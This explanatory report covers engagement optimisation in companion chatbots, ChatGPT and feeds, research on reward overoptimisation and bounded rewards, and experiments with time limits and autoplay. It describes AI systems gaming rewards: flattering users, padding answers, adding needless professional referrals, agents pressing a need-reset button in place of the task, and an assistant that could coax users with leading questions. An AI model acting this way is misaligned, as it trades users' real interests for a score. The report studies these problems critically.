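Companion chatbots seem to make some lonely people feel better, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Users felt heard, which appears to explain the relief. Experiments lasting a week also found that loneliness fell. In a separate six-week study, college students assigned a wellness companion improved in general well-being compared with students who didn't get one.

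As in the models of temptation, the value of a recommendation depends on what the person would otherwise do. Someone alone at two in the morning may have no friend to call, so a companion that helps her more than YouTube would is a real gain. Human company may help more when it's available. In one study in the review, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The comparison somewhat favoured the humans, because the pairs had first met face to face and it's unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

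Longer-term evidence is less encouraging but also less reliable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people accounted for the link. Users chose for themselves whether to keep their companions, so people whose lives were getting worse may have been more likely to continue. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who didn't answer the second survey, but this can't fully make up for the missing answers.

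*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises research finding that AI companions can relieve passing loneliness, but that heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and deepen loneliness, particularly for people who already have little human support. These people may therefore gain the most from short conversations and also be most at risk from long ones. If so, conversation length would be a poor measure of benefit for the users companion apps say they help. A proper test would require assigning people to different amounts of use, including hours a day, which neither of the four-week trials did.

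### Return visits and growth targets at OpenAI

OpenAI describes a different aim for ChatGPT from the one in the Chai paper. In its August 2025 post *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, which also introduced break reminders, OpenAI rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. It says it cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product often means it worked.

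OpenAI says in the same post that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Returning can be a sign of usefulness, as when a person asks about a lab result, gets a clear explanation and comes back a week later with a tax question. But the anxious student who seeks reassurance every evening also returns daily, and so might the participants in Kirk's trial who wanted their chatbot more and liked it less. OpenAI argues that its interests match its users' because people subscribe to a product that helps them, but people may also pay to keep a product they have become attached to.

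OpenAI had hoped to reach 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 but was only nearing that figure seven months later, according to internal information reported by Palazzolo and Woo in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*. Growth then accelerated. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said in Alex Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI* that weekly users had gone from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months and that "we're staying very focused on how fast ChatGPT is growing".

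A target for weekly users is consistent with OpenAI's statement about time. It counts a person once a week whether she asks one question or talks for forty hours, so longer conversations don't directly raise the count. Anything that keeps people from skipping a week does raise it, and that could include attachment as well as usefulness.

Warmth appears to affect growth. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early 2026 that growth had slowed after the release of GPT-5, which some users found colder than GPT-4o and less of an advance than they had expected. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth recovered with two later updates, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which made the model warmer. This is the company's own explanation, and the updates may have helped in other ways. Still, it gives OpenAI a commercial reason to increase warmth, which in the British trial raised attachment without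 improving emotional health. An earlier New York Times investigation, published in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), concluded that adjusting ChatGPT to appeal to more people had made it riskier for some of them, and raised the question of whether making it safer would slow its growth.

OpenAI has started to publish some usage figures. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch. An average of under 15 minutes a day is far lower than one would expect from a product built to fill an evening, but it is a poor guide to the small group with very long sessions, who could number many thousands on a service this large. For adults, OpenAI classifies a monthly sample of a million messages by subject. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT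 Data* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 28% were for practical guidance, 21% for writing and 20% for seeking information. Those are mostly requests that an answer can satisfy, which fits OpenAI's description of its product. The figures on time and subject don't measure how often people got what they came for.

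## Training rewards that level off

OpenAI says that it doesn't want people to linger in ChatGPT, but training an assistant still requires a score to increase. Some researchers keep an imperfect reward and limit how much a system can gain from it, as the thirty-minute cap did for the invented viewer. Most of this work is on language models trained against a reward model, and it builds on measurements of how far that training can go before the answers get worse.

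### Where quality peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made those measurements at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and defined true quality as its score. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones, which served as the proxy.

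The experiments used two optimisation methods. In "best-of-n", the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, true quality rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The researchers measured how hard they had pushed by how far the model had moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the KL divergence. For each answer the optimised model gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, then average over the answers. A KL of 0 means nothing has changed, and a KL of 4 means that the answers are typically about 55 times likelier than before. The distance d is the square root of the KL. True quality R, relative to the starting model, then follows one of two formulas:

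Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the improvement wears off. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

| Distance d | KL | Answers to choose from | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
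| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

In this example, choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from 22,000 gives no better quality than choosing it from six. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72 and falls back to zero when d reaches 7.39.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality held up better under optimisation. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

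Some newer training methods learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Discouraging long answers didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

These curves may understate the danger for products trained on approval. They measure the gap between a proxy and the raters' choices, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second gap, between what raters choose and what they really want. If people prefer replies that take their side, even a perfect predictor of approval will reward flattery, and the measured curve may never fall.

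### Stopping early

If a company stops training when true quality peaks, it keeps the gain and avoids the decline. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model has much the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made training settle sooner but didn't change true quality at a given distance from the starting model. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

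Knowing when to stop is harder, because the proxy's score keeps rising after actual quality has peaked. The company needs evidence of quality that is independent of the reward. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update didn't provide that evidence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for a rule based on how much preference data a company has. They used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best quality they could reach followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The square root of log M grows by only 40% over that range, so each further improvement takes many times more data. Their theory also implies that the safe KL grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL.

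The formula fitted well, with an R² of at least 0.97 when the labels had no noise, though for the smallest proxy a formula using log M fitted about as well. The researchers have not tested the rule with human ratings. They also selected or reweighted stored answers instead of training a model, so for a working assistant the rule is still a hypothesis.

Collecting new ratings during training might work better than stopping. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add βd log k to quality under reinforcement learning. At the peak in the invented example, four rounds would raise quality from 1.36 to 3.24. The calculation assumes that each round goes as well as the first, an assumption they didn't test.

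Stopping early also ends training on every kind of question at the same time. A model may already be exploiting the reward on medical questions while its answers about cooking are still poor, so no single stopping point suits both.

### Rewards with diminishing returns

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, address this by making further reward worth less once an answer is good. They choose a reference answer for each prompt and subtract its score, r_ref, from the new answer's score, r. The model then trains on

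u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the chance that a rater prefers the new answer to the reference. Once that chance is close to 100%, raising the score further adds almost no reward. The table shows how much reward an answer gains when its centred score, r − r_ref, rises by two points. The last column uses σ without the logarithm, a variant tried in later work.

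| Centred score | Gain in raw reward | Gain in log σ | Gain in σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −4 to −2 | 2 | 1.891 | 0.101 |
| From 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.566 | 0.381 |
| From 5 to 7 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With the raw reward, improving an excellent answer is rewarded as much as improving a bad one. The log-sigmoid gives more reward for improving bad answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of two answers that raters would prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores increases the probability of the second relative to the first by a factor of about ten, although a reader would hardly notice the difference and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably. Training on the transformed scores increases it by a factor of only 1.01.

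The researchers tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, training it separately to be helpful and to be harmless. According to two automated judges, the transformed reward produced better answers than the raw reward, no matter how far training had moved the model from its starting point. It also reduced two tricks the raw reward had encouraged: formatting answers as lists, and telling people to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Scores varied less, with fewer terrible answers and fewer suspiciously high-scoring ones.

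A reference that is too low stops improvement while answers are still poor, and one that is too high leaves the reward almost unchanged. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference for each question at about the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on that question. Using the log-sigmoid with one fixed reference for every question gave worse results than the raw reward. Like the cap on viewing time, this method requires somebody to know what counts as good enough.

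The transform also changes how rewards combine. Suppose raters would prefer one answer to the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness, while a second answer gets 45% and 99%. Adding the raw scores makes the two answers equal, because the second answer's harmlessness makes up for its lower helpfulness. Adding the transformed scores favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8. This could help where a company mixes approval with other signals, as OpenAI did. A reply's charm would do less to offset an error, provided that another signal detects the error.

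A transform that makes a reward level off never changes which of two answers scores higher on that reward, so it makes no difference to best-of-n with one reward or to a feed that sorts posts by one score. It matters in training, where a gain on one question is weighed against gains on other questions and against the penalty for drifting from the original model.

### A bounded reward

The log-sigmoid is bounded above but not below, so a very bad answer can still get a hugely negative reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and train on σ(r − r_ref), averaged over several reference answers. This reward lies between 0 and 1. It rises fastest when an answer is about as good as the reference, which is where training begins, and flattens as answers improve further.

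The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family with different versions of the reward. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate | Answer length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
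| Clipped to a band around the running average | 0% | 3.4 times |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Bounded sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

The clipped reward also has a ceiling but failed completely, so a ceiling alone is not enough. It failed possibly because its ceiling rises with the average, much as each winning version of a product becomes the baseline for the next launch test. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rescaled reward also depends on running values and did well.

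The log-sigmoid's poor result doesn't refute Wang and colleagues, because they compared models at equal distances from the starting point, while Fu and colleagues compared models after one pass through the training data. Some of the differences in the table depend on when Fu and colleagues took the measurement.

Fu and colleagues report that bounding the reward had only a limited effect on the win rate of the best saved version. The bound mainly kept quality high for longer, which makes the timing of an early stop less critical. The reward curve also tended to flatten while quality was still high, so a company could stop training when it sees the plateau.

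The benefit varied across models and training methods. With raw rewards, the win rate of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model fell to zero, while the bounded reward kept it stable. A Qwen model improved steadily with either reward. The benefit was smaller with a training method that has no critic, the part of the software that estimates future reward. The researchers take this as a sign that much of the benefit comes from stabilizing the critic, which has trouble learning very large rewards. If so, the bound partly fixes a numerical problem, and the results are weaker evidence about Goodhart's law.

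To check the automated judges, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers themselves. They preferred the trained model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automated judge's 68.5%. They judged which answer was better, not whether anyone had received enough help.

### Good enough on some goals

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean looking for a good enough option instead of the best one. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this to assistants with a method called SITAlign. The designer picks one goal to maximise and sets a minimum for each of the others. SITAlign enforces the minimums while the assistant writes, so the designer can change them without retraining the model.

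The paper's evidence for thresholds comes from a harmlessness reward that scores answers from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so raising scores much above −12 would add little safety.

Suppose an assistant has three possible replies to a question about medication. The frank reply scores 8 for helpfulness and −14 for harmlessness, the careful reply 7 and −11, and the evasive reply 4 and −3. The evasive reply has the highest total, but choosing the most helpful reply that scores at least −12 for harmlessness would select the careful one.

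In the main test, SITAlign had to match or beat the starting model on harmlessness in half of GPT-4's comparisons. It did so, and beat a rival method based on weighted sums by 22.3% on helpfulness. The rival scored higher on harmlessness, as expected from a method that keeps maximising it. Raising SITAlign's threshold made its answers less helpful, and beyond a certain level it hardly improved harmlessness.

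The mathematical guarantee limits how far SITAlign can fall short of the ideal solution to the designer's problem. The limit is looser when the ideal solution differs greatly from the starting model or when the thresholds are high. Individual replies can still fail the standard, because the constraint applies to an average. In the medication example, an assistant could give the frank reply, which fails, a third of the time and the careful reply otherwise, and the average harmlessness would be exactly −12. The method also takes more computation, because it evaluates ten candidates for each next word or word fragment and estimates where each would lead.

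Satisficing helps with the goals that have thresholds, but the main goal still has no ceiling. If a company made approval the main goal, the assistant could flatter users as much as the thresholds on the other goals allowed. Requiring a minimum level of approval and maximising accuracy would be safer. The paper does not settle whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation.

### Choosing from the best ordinary actions

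A quantiliser, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search. It takes a set of ordinary actions, such as the replies an assistant would give before any training on approval, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the best fraction q, for example the top 1%.

Because the quantiliser spreads its choice over the whole top fraction, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the harm from ordinary behaviour, whatever flaws the proxy has. Suppose one ordinary reply in 10,000 is disastrous but scores very highly on the proxy. A program that searches for the highest score will choose such a reply whenever it finds one. With q = 1%, the quantiliser chooses one at most 1% of the time. Its KL divergence from ordinary behaviour is also at most log 100, or about 4.6, however high the proxy's scores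 go.

When the proxy is right, choosing at random from the top 1% of replies gives worse results than choosing the highest-scoring one. If scores follow a bell curve, the random choice averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 replies averages nearly 3.9.

The guarantee also depends on how good the ordinary behaviour is. It protects well against rare disasters, but flattery isn't rare. If 5% of ordinary replies flatter the user and the proxy scores flattery highly, every reply in the top 1% could be flattering. Yao and colleagues found some deference even in models that had never trained on approval, so a quantiliser built on such a model could still be sycophantic.

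### Rewards for meeting a need

These methods all limit what a system gains from one answer or choice, whereas a homeostatic reward tracks a need over time. The name comes from homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature or water level steady. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) traces the idea to Keramati and Gutkin, who defined reward as a fall in "drive", a measure of how far the body is from meeting its needs. They proved that seeking this reward is equivalent to seeking stability.

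Suppose the invented viewer needs 30 minutes of entertainment, and his drive after t minutes is ((t − 30)/30)². It falls from 1 to 0 over the first 30 minutes, so the system has earned 1 point by then. If he keeps watching, the drive rises again and the system loses points. Its total is back to 0 at 60 minutes and is −3 at 90. Unlike the capped metric, this reward penalises excess viewing. It matches the viewer's benefit exactly, apart from the units, because the formula has the right target and shape, which nobody knows for a real viewer.

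Rewards that level off are supposed to make a system less inclined to go to extremes. Pihlakas and Pyykkö have proposed simple simulated worlds for testing whether AI systems can pursue such bounded goals. Metoyer asked the narrower question of whether a bounded reward stops a system from cheating.

### An agent that could reset its own needs

Metoyer trained software agents in small grid worlds. In the main one, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earns up to 1 point, depending on how soon it finishes. It also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grows a little with every step. The drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

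The agent's satiation reward at each step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it. Suppose the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.40, back up to 0.50 and then down to 0.10. The rewards are 0.35, −0.10 and 0.40, which add up to 0.65. The intermediate values cancel, so the total is always the starting drive minus the final drive. Since the drive can't be negative, the agent can't earn more than 0.75 in total, whatever actions it takes.

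Metoyer then gave the agent a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start earns the full 0.75 immediately. If the needs grow and the agent presses it again, the agent only regains the reward lost to that growth. The button can never push the total above 0.75, whereas finishing the task earns almost another point.

With the button, the agent learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs. Without it, the agent succeeded in 71 of 80 runs that were otherwise the same. In a second grid world, the results were 0 of 20 with the button and 20 of 20 without it. Here are the results for one setting in the first world, where Metoyer also tried charging for each press:

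| Training reward | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| With satiation reward, no button | 20 of 20 |
| With satiation reward and free button | 1 of 20 |
| Each press costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Each press costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| Each press costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

The satiation reward helped a lot until the agent could fill its own needs by pressing a button, and then it was worse than no satiation reward. A modest penalty for each press solved the problem, although the agents learned more slowly than they did without a button. Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too small.

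The failed agents would have earned more reward by finishing the task. Metoyer replayed successful solutions on 200 layouts of each world. Pressing the button once or twice and then finishing the task earned at least 1.46 points, with later rewards counting slightly less. An agent that never finishes can earn at most 0.75, and the failed agents in the first world averaged about 0.7. The best policy on every layout still solved the task, so the bound had removed any incentive to abandon it, but the learning algorithm failed to find that policy.

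The failed agents chose among their seven actions almost at random, and in some settings they pressed the button less often than chance would predict. Metoyer suspects that agents acting at random already collected nearly all of the satiation reward, and that these frequent small rewards obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

Agents sometimes wasted their time even without a button. When needs grew quickly, they repeatedly picked up the key and dropped it, because each pick-up relieved one need. This happened in 18 of 20 runs at one fast rate of growth and in none at the two slowest rates. These agents earned far less reward than they could have, because their other two needs stayed high.

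This single-author preprint covers one learning algorithm in two very simple worlds. Metoyer didn't check that solving the task was the best policy until after the experiments, and the check assumed a full view of the layout, which the agents lacked. Still, the difference between 2 of 80 and 71 of 80 is far too large to be chance, and Metoyer recorded the prediction before the runs. The result is good evidence that capping a reward doesn't guarantee that a system will learn the intended behaviour, but it can't be used to estimate how often an assistant or a feed would fail in the same way.

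### Caps in real products

The published ranking formulas described earlier don't level off over the course of a person's evening. Facebook capped the weight for live video, which limited how strongly those posts could outrank others but didn't limit how much people watched. OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell whether ChatGPT's training rewards go through a saturating transform. Wang and colleagues included researchers at Google DeepMind, but their paper reports experiments with a research model and doesn't describe a product.

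A company could also use a bounded reward without limiting how long people stay. The reward for Chai's companion app was a probability, so it couldn't exceed 100%, but that bound applied to each reply and nothing limited the number of replies. Early stopping wouldn't have helped either, because picking the best of four replies was already enough to lengthen conversations, even though it changes the model's output only slightly (a KL divergence of about 0.6).

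A cap that followed a person's satiation point would have to apply to the whole visit, as a homeostatic reward does. In a grid world, the programmer decides what the agent needs and can read the exact level at every step. A company would have to estimate a user's needs from her behaviour or her answers, and that estimate would be another proxy. Relying on that estimate might also give the system something like Metoyer's button. An assistant rewarded when users said they had what they came for could learn to get them to say so, for instance by ending each conversation with a leading question.

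## Time limits, pauses and autoplay switches

Users can limit their own visits, or an app can give them more chances to stop, so that the company doesn't have to estimate when they have had enough. Phones, video services and assistants already offer tools for this, and researchers have tested several of them on people.

### How apps remove the points where people stop

A newspaper has a last page, and a television episode ends with credits. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) uses the term "stopping cues" for such signals that it may be time to do something else. Infinite scroll removes the last page by loading more posts whenever the reader nears the bottom. Autoplay removes the pause after the credits; on Netflix, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. Notifications reach people who have already stopped, who then have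 to decide again. In the two-selves model, all three would give the reflective self fewer chances to end the session.

In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American users, who said that autoplay and recommendations mainly weakened their sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. According to the Nebraska Attorney General's Office, which is suing TikTok, the company's internal documents similarly describe infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications as features that "limit user agency".

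Four kinds of tool put some of the stopping points back:

- With a limit chosen in advance, a person decides at a calm moment how long to spend, and software blocks the app when the time is up.
- A reminder tells people how long they have been using an app but leaves it open.
- Friction makes it slower or more awkward to open an app or carry on.
- A default that ends the session stops the app unless the person acts, as when Netflix waits for a click before the next episode.

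Products often combine these measures. TikTok's prompt for teenagers, for example, is a reminder that also adds some friction by requiring a passcode to continue.

### Limits people choose in advance

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested time limits on 1,933 American adults with Android phones between March and July 2020. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an app made for the study that recorded every five seconds which app was open, but not what the person viewed in it. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day before the experiment.

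A randomly chosen 60% of participants could set a daily limit for any app on their phone. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit on impulse. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some people could then "snooze" the limit at once, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes for more time, and some couldn't extend it at all. Separately, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks.

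| Change compared with people who weren't offered the tool | Payment | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use of the six apps | −56 minutes during the three weeks | −22 minutes over twelve weeks |
| Daily use after the payment ended | −19 minutes, then −12 | Limits stayed available |
| Daily use of other apps on the phone | No detectable change | +12 minutes |
| Daily use of the six apps on other devices (self-reported) | −8 minutes | +4 minutes |
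| Well-being | +0.09 standard deviations | +0.04 (not significant) |

Setting a limit was optional, but 78% of the people who could set one still had a limit tight enough to matter in the final weeks, and about 4% opted out permanently. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the time-limit feature for another three weeks. The limits they chose would have cut their previous phone use by 53 minutes a day, but the actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people snoozed the limits.

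Both groups were less likely to report losing sleep to their phones or using them longer than intended. The gain in well-being from the payment came mostly from better concentration, and neither tool had a significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

### How the model gets from 22 minutes to 31%

Allcott and colleagues are best known for their estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps. They derived the figure from a model rather than measuring it directly in the experiment. In the model, people feel a temptation at the moment of use that they don't account for when planning their day. Use also builds a habit, which increases later use and fades over time.

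Paying people $2.50 an hour to use the apps less cut daily use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so cutting it by a full hour would take about $2.68 an hour. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, the same reduction that a price of 2.68 × 24.3/60 = $1.09 an hour would produce. If the limits removed all temptation, as the calculation assumes, temptation acts like a subsidy of $1.09 for every hour on the apps.

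The third step adds habit. In the model, the stock of habit s changes from one three-week period to the next according to

s (next period) = ρ × (s + x),

where x is current use and ρ is the share of habit that survives. The researchers estimate ρ from the way the payment's effect faded after it ended, from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12. They get about 0.30, and they find that each unit of habit adds 1.15 units of use. If someone's use stays constant, her stock of habit settles at ρ/(1 − ρ), or 0.43, times that use. Every minute she spends then leads to another 1.15 × 0.43 = 0.49 minutes through habit, those extra minutes build more habit, and so on. The 24.3 minutes therefore grow to 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153.

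Including habit thus doubles the estimate, and the data support this step least. If it were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits faded. Instead, it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues note this tension and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. They measured an average reduction of 16% over the twelve weeks.

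Other assumptions could make 31% too low. If the limits removed only part of the temptation, which seems likely given how often people snoozed them, the true share is higher. The model also leaves out how one person's use affects her friends' use, and it assumes that demand is linear. The participants had answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, so they weren't typical Americans, although reweighting them to match the population raised the estimate. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided people through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect.

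In the model, what is good for people is defined as what they would choose in advance. By this definition, someone who plans on half an hour of Instagram and then spends an hour talking to an old friend has a self-control problem. According to a summary from Brookings, an American research institute, digital addiction drives about a third of social media use, but the estimate also covers web browsers, which people use for many other things. The effect also varies widely around the average. When the researchers let temptation differ between participants, the modelled effect was under 10 minutes a day for 26% of them and over 100 minutes for 13%.

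### Switching off autoplay

The Netflix experiment tested a default that ends the session. In summer 2023 the researchers recruited 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned off autoplay. Half of them, chosen at random, switched it off for 10 to 17 days. The researchers compared viewing times with those from the previous six months, using the records Netflix must give customers who ask for their data.

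People without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day than the change in the other group would have predicted, and their sessions were almost 18 minutes shorter. Before the study, participants watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. Gaps between episodes grew by only 24 seconds on average, and the time between sessions didn't change significantly. A short pause seems to have been enough for some people to stop, and they don't seem to have made up for it by coming back sooner. One participant said that pressing the button a third time made it obvious that this was the third episode. *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, from UChicago News, quotes the study's lead author as saying that the usual five seconds are "hardly enough time" for viewers to reconsider.

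Daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix, but it rose less in the group without autoplay. The viewing records don't show whether people were awake. Several participants said they fell asleep to Netflix, and with autoplay on, episodes keep playing while they sleep. Some of the 21-minute reduction may therefore be video that nobody would have seen, which would make the effect on waking hours smaller.

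Before the experiment, 62% of participants disagreed with a statement in favour of autoplay, yet all of them had it on. Netflix puts the switch in the account settings, which are available only in a web browser, while 92% of participants watched on a smart television. This suggests many people keep autoplay on because it is the default. But of those who tried switching it off, about half planned to turn it back on, a third planned to leave it off, and 13% were undecided. Those who wanted it back mostly mentioned convenience, such as not having to leave a comfortable position to find the remote.

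The researchers suggest letting viewers choose how many episodes play before Netflix stops, which could satisfy both sides. Someone who plans to watch two episodes could then watch both without getting out of bed and still have a natural stopping point.

### A pause before the app opens

The app one sec also adds friction, but before a session starts. When someone opens Instagram, for example, it makes them wait a moment and then asks whether they still want to go in. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports that this cut actual openings by 57% in a six-week field experiment with 280 participants. On average, participants turned back at the pause in 36% of their attempts. Since that alone can't account for a 57% drop, they must also have tried to open the apps about a third less often.

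Someone who opens Instagram half as often may stay longer each time, so fewer openings don't necessarily mean less use. The researchers also have an interest in the result, since one sec says on its website that Grüning, the field experiment's first author, is part of its team. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app* summarises a dissertation that adds an online experiment with 500 people, in which the app again reduced use, and a longer study that followed 1,039 users for an average of 13 weeks. Many people evidently keep the pause for months, although this study may miss those who deleted the app in the first few days.

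Another app, Wellspent, combines limits with friction. Users set a time limit for the apps they find most problematic, and see a full-screen prompt to stop when they reach it. In a randomised trial described in *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, people with the app spent less time on their most problematic social media apps and reported less problematic phone use overall, but didn't become significantly more confident in their self-control. This fits the idea that people have to keep using such tools to benefit from them, and may not learn a lasting skill.

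### Reminders that people dismiss

Reminders have the weakest record. A review cited in *Before You Scroll Again* found that strong lockouts outperform notifications, although the lockouts frustrate many users. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* used only built-in iPhone features and made them easy to ignore. Participants' old habits started to return after a few days.

TikTok has tested a prompt of this kind on teenagers. By default, it appears after 60 minutes of daily use, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), and users must enter a passcode to continue, which KEYT describes as an active decision. In TikTok's experiment, average use fell 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. The figures became public because lawyers for the state of Kentucky failed to redact them properly in a lawsuit against the company.

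According to the complaint, TikTok's first measure of success for the tool was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (ABC News) reports the allegation that the company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. A 10% fall would have left them at about 98 minutes a day, well over the hour at which the prompt appears. TikTok called it irresponsible to publish the documents, which a court has since sealed, and said it has "robust safeguards" (Louisville Public Media, 2024).

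Kentucky's lawyers chose which passages to quote, and because the documents are sealed, outsiders can't check how many teenagers took part or for how long. But TikTok measured the 1.5 minutes itself, and it had good reason to publish a better figure. According to IT-Online, the European Commission has reached a similar preliminary view that TikTok's time tools are easy to dismiss and add little friction.

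The contrast with one sec probably has several causes. People install one sec because they want to use their phones less, while TikTok gave its prompt to teenagers who hadn't asked for it. The pause in one sec also comes before the first video, when the person has the least to give up, whereas TikTok's prompt interrupts someone who has been watching for an hour.

No public trial appears to have tested whether break reminders in ChatGPT or other assistants help. The evidence from video doesn't transfer directly, because an assistant already stops after every reply and waits for the user to write. People are more likely to stay because of what the reply says, such as a closing question or the promise of "one more thing" that held people longest in the goodbye experiment. Removing such hooks might help more than adding a reminder, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

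OpenAI could run the test fairly easily by showing reminders to a random half of the people who have long conversations. Session length would be a poor measure on its own, because a person might close the window and return ten minutes later. The company would need to track use over the whole evening and ask people the next day whether they were glad to have stopped.

### Software that learns when to suggest a break

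Most reminders appear after a fixed time. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2022) instead designed software that works out how often to suggest a break to each user. In their model, good recommendations make people come back more often, but frequent use exhausts their interest, which recovers only when they rest. Ecologists use the same equations for predators and prey. Visits fall when a feed uses up a person's interest, just as many foxes starve after they multiply and eat most of the rabbits.

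Let p be the share of a user's requests that the software answers by suggesting a break instead of showing an item. The rate at which he makes requests settles at

(γ/δ) × 1/(1 − p) × (1 − (α/β)/(1 − p)).

Here α is how fast his use declines when nothing rewards it, β is how strongly recommendations increase it, γ is how fast his interest recovers, and δ is how fast use exhausts that interest. The rate is highest when p = 1 − 2α/β, or with no breaks if that number is negative. The table shows the results for three invented users, with γ/δ set to 10.

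| α/β | Best share of breaks | Requests without breaks | Requests with breaks | Items shown with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 6 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 7.5 | 10 | 5 |

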